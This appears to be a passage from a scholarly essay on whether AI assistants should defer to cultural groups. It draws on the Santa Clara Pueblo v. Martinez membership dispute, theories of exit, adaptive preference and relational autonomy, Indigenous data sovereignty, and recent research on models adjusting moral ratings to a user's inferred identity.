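Chandran Kukathas distrusted both courts and group rights. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) and later in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argued that people may live together under rules that liberals dislike, as long as anyone who wants to leave can. He granted that someone could lose a great deal by leaving, but denied that this makes them unfree to leave.

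The pueblo's code shows how much a member can lose by renouncing her membership. An adult who wants to renounce must appear before the council, which questions her to make sure she understands the consequences and then votes on whether to let her go. She has 30 days to leave her home on pueblo land. She can never rejoin or apply to live there again, and any member who helps her exercise a member's rights may be fined up to $1,000. These terms don't apply to members who move away without formally renouncing their membership, as about 150 had done by the time of the trial.

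Okin replied to the argument from exit in a 2002 essay. She argued that girls in patriarchal groups often receive less schooling and marry younger, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to. She also thought it wrong to make a woman choose between her rights and her culture. This applies directly to Martinez, where a woman complained that her children might have to leave, so the right to leave did not help her.

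The communitarian view further weakens the argument from exit. If an attachment is part of who Martinez is, she would lose more than a house and some grazing land by leaving. So the more seriously someone takes the idea of a socially constituted self, the less they can rely on exit to protect mistreated members.

Leaving an assistant is much easier than leaving a pueblo. If the speakers of Maite's language ran their own assistant, she could privately consult another one. But if dissenters left, that would change what the community's assistant learned. Suppose 30 of 100 members reject a rule and 20 of those 30 switch to a different assistant. Dissenters then make up 10 of the remaining 80 users, so their share of the data falls from 30% to 12.5% even though nobody has changed their mind.

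### When a member accepts the rule

Some women in the pueblo may have thought the ordinance was right. A developer would have to decide whether to take their approval at face value, since people sometimes lower their expectations to fit what they can get. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer who carried bricks for less pay than men and with no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because it had never occurred to her that her situation could be different. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction can't show whether they are being treated justly. She proposed judging their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having a say in politics.

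Someone has to write that list, and *Political Morality and Culture*, a review essay on Nussbaum's book and another on women's rights in minority cultures, criticizes philosophers for typically assuming, without enough argument, that their own conception of justice holds everywhere. A developer who discounts a woman's approval of her group's rule because the rule fails his list could easily be misreading her, and she would have no way to correct him. The charge of adaptation can also be made against someone who objects to a rule. A council member could have said that Martinez's objections showed how far American ideas had shaped her.

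Serene Khader's account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) would be safer to build on. She treats a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, grew out of bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she doesn't conclude that the person lacks a will of her own. Someone who accepts a bad rule may be making a sensible bargain, such as giving up a claim to land to keep her family's support. Khader would have outsiders discuss their suspicion with the person and help widen her options. An assistant could follow this advice by telling a woman who accepts the ordinance that other members are contesting it, and then letting her think about it.

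### Formed by a group without being represented by it

Feminist philosophers have also worked out how a person can owe her identity to others and still speak for herself. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar named this family of views in their collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Many critics had dismissed autonomy, or governing one's own life, as the ideal of a self-sufficient man. Mackenzie and Stoljar kept the ideal but rejected the assumption that it requires self-sufficiency. They held that people develop the abilities they need to govern themselves, such as imagination and trust in their own judgment, through relationships, which can also damage those abilities.

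Accounts of relational autonomy differ over what else it requires. Some require only that a person has reflected on her commitments in the right way. Others also require that she regard herself as entitled to answer for her own views, which is hard if her family or council never listens to her. The more demanding accounts may imply that a devout woman who willingly defers to her elders lacks autonomy. It seems better to treat her deference as her own decision, so long as she could withdraw it.

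This view matters for value learning because it separates two claims that people easily confuse: that the pueblo partly made Julia Martinez who she was, and that the council could therefore speak for her. The second claim gives the council power over her, and it doesn't follow from the first, because the same upbringing that tied her to the pueblo also gave her the standards by which she judged its rule. A communitarian can accept everything Sandel wrote about encumbered selves and still hold that Martinez was the authority on what she believed.

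The council may still have had authority over enrolment, but that authority needs a different basis, such as its election by the members or the need for one rule about shared land. A developer can respect both the member and the council by recording separately what the member thinks, what the group requires, and who has the power to decide. An assistant could then have told Martinez that the council did not count her children as members and that the decision was the council's to make. It could also have explained how she might petition the council, without having to say that a true Santa Claran would accept the rule.

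### A collective say over data

Indigenous peoples increasingly claim authority as groups over data about them, partly because outsiders have often collected it without giving anything back. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga set out its own principles in 2018. Under those principles, an individual's rights should be balanced against those of her groups, and collective rights take priority in some contexts.

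Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has developed speech recognition on such terms. In 2018 it gathered about 300 hours of labelled recordings from some 2,500 people in ten days. It holds the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which is meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori. Abundant Intelligences, a wider Indigenous-led research programme, began in 2023 with six years of funding to develop AI around Indigenous knowledge.

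Individual consent alone would not protect the other members of the group. If Maite gives a company recordings of her mother's stories, the company can build a product that imitates how everyone in the village speaks. Her neighbours bear some of the consequences, so they have a reasonable claim to a say.

But suppose the village puts its recordings under a guardian, who refuses when Maite wants to publish hers so that any phone can understand the language. The guardian's control is an external protection when it limits the company, but an internal restriction when it limits Maite. The guardian could control the pooled archive while Maite remains free to publish stories she recorded herself, if her mother agrees. Maite should also be able to withdraw her recordings, although that is hard to do completely once someone has trained a model on them. The CARE Principles give a people authority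 over its data, but a community still has to decide who exercises that authority and whether a member can appeal.

### Guessing who the user is

A system can also side with a group without anyone deciding that it should, if it infers who the user is and adjusts its answers. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested this in July with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each of 12,000 conversations, the user mentioned one of twenty occupations, such as judge, debt collector or community organiser, and talked about work in morally neutral terms. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one act was from 0 to 100. The ten acts included killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law.

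In both models, the ratings for every act varied with the user's occupation. For breaking the law, the average ratings for the harshest and most lenient occupations were 21.7 points apart in Gemini and 36.2 in GPT. Fourie and colleagues also report eta squared, the share of the variation in an act's ratings that occupation accounts for. By convention, a value of 0.14 or more is large. The values ranged from 0.106 for killing to 0.613 for deceiving in Gemini, and from 0.196 for causing pain to 0.727 for deceiving in GPT.

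Eta squared can exaggerate the practical effect. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied, so even a medium share of that variation is very small. Some of the larger shifts may also reflect different readings of the question. To a casino pit boss, "cheating" suggests marked cards, which a model may reasonably rate differently from cheating at a family board game. Both models are small, date from 2025 and answered without extended reasoning, so newer systems may behave differently. The study also covered only occupations, which don't have the same moral significance as a people or a faith.

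In the pilot, Fourie and colleagues wanted a comparison group of users with no occupation, but gave up because the models attributed a profession to the user even after a generic conversation. If models infer ethnicity or religion as readily, a woman who asks in Tewa whether a membership rule is fair might unknowingly get an answer adjusted to what Santa Clarans supposedly think.

The people who ask such questions are also unlikely to be typical members. Suppose that 30 of 100 members reject a rule, and that half of them ask an assistant about it, compared with one in ten of the others. Then 15 of the 22 people who ask are dissenters. An assistant that assumed each of them held the majority view would be wrong about two-thirds of them, even if it was right about what most of the group believes. It should at least tell a user when it is relying on a guess about who she is.

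### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026) would limit how far any system may adapt to a group. In their workshop paper, *Position*, they argue that human preferences are often a bad target even when a whole community shares them. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. They also cite surveys in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt report that getting jobs through personal connections is common. A system that adapted to such views would help entrench practices that many of the same people would like to escape.

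One proposal sets a floor for AI systems, which should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, a system may adapt freely to local language and manners. It may also adapt to real differences in values, such as how much people rely on their families in old age, as long as neither side requires it to breach the floor. It may not, for example, treat bribery as acceptable where bribery is normal.

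The obvious objection is that this floor is itself the product of one culture. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) draws on feminist theories of knowledge to argue that all judgments come from some social position, and asks whose perspectives a system puts at the centre and what the system loses by pursuing coherence. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that developers can't recognise imbalances of power without knowing the context. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) is more hopeful that language models could combine many human standpoints, but warns that calling the models' usual talk of rights and inclusion unbiased turns "one historically situated morality into the neutral baseline".

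Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a tradition. They reply that each part of it is judged by something other than opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. This defends accuracy well, since the date of the ordinance doesn't depend on anyone's culture. It defends competence less well, because someone must choose which results count. They accept that an educational recommendation could be judged by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They leave that choice to the user's goal, or to legitimate disagreement where the goal is contested, so their floor would not settle which school is better for Maite's son.

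The Martinez case exposes a more serious difficulty. The trial judge and the appeals court disagreed about whether the ordinance was lawful, and the Supreme Court left the question open. If lawfulness means predictable rules, the ordinance meets that standard fairly well. It was clearer than the case-by-case decisions before it, and clearer than the current procedure for older applicants, in which the council need not give reasons and no court can review the result. Kazeev and Phan want their floor to stop AI systems from endorsing caste segregation, but a segregated village can also have predictable rules and accurate records. To protect Martinez, they would have to add that women and men have equal standing, a moral commitment that can't be checked against an external benchmark the way a date can.

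That commitment may well be right, and a company could adopt it openly and defend it. Even without it, an accurate and honest assistant would help dissenters, because groups often defend a disputed rule by appealing to its age. It could have told Martinez that the ordinance dated from 1939 and that the council used to decide each case separately. She could have raised those facts at the next meeting.
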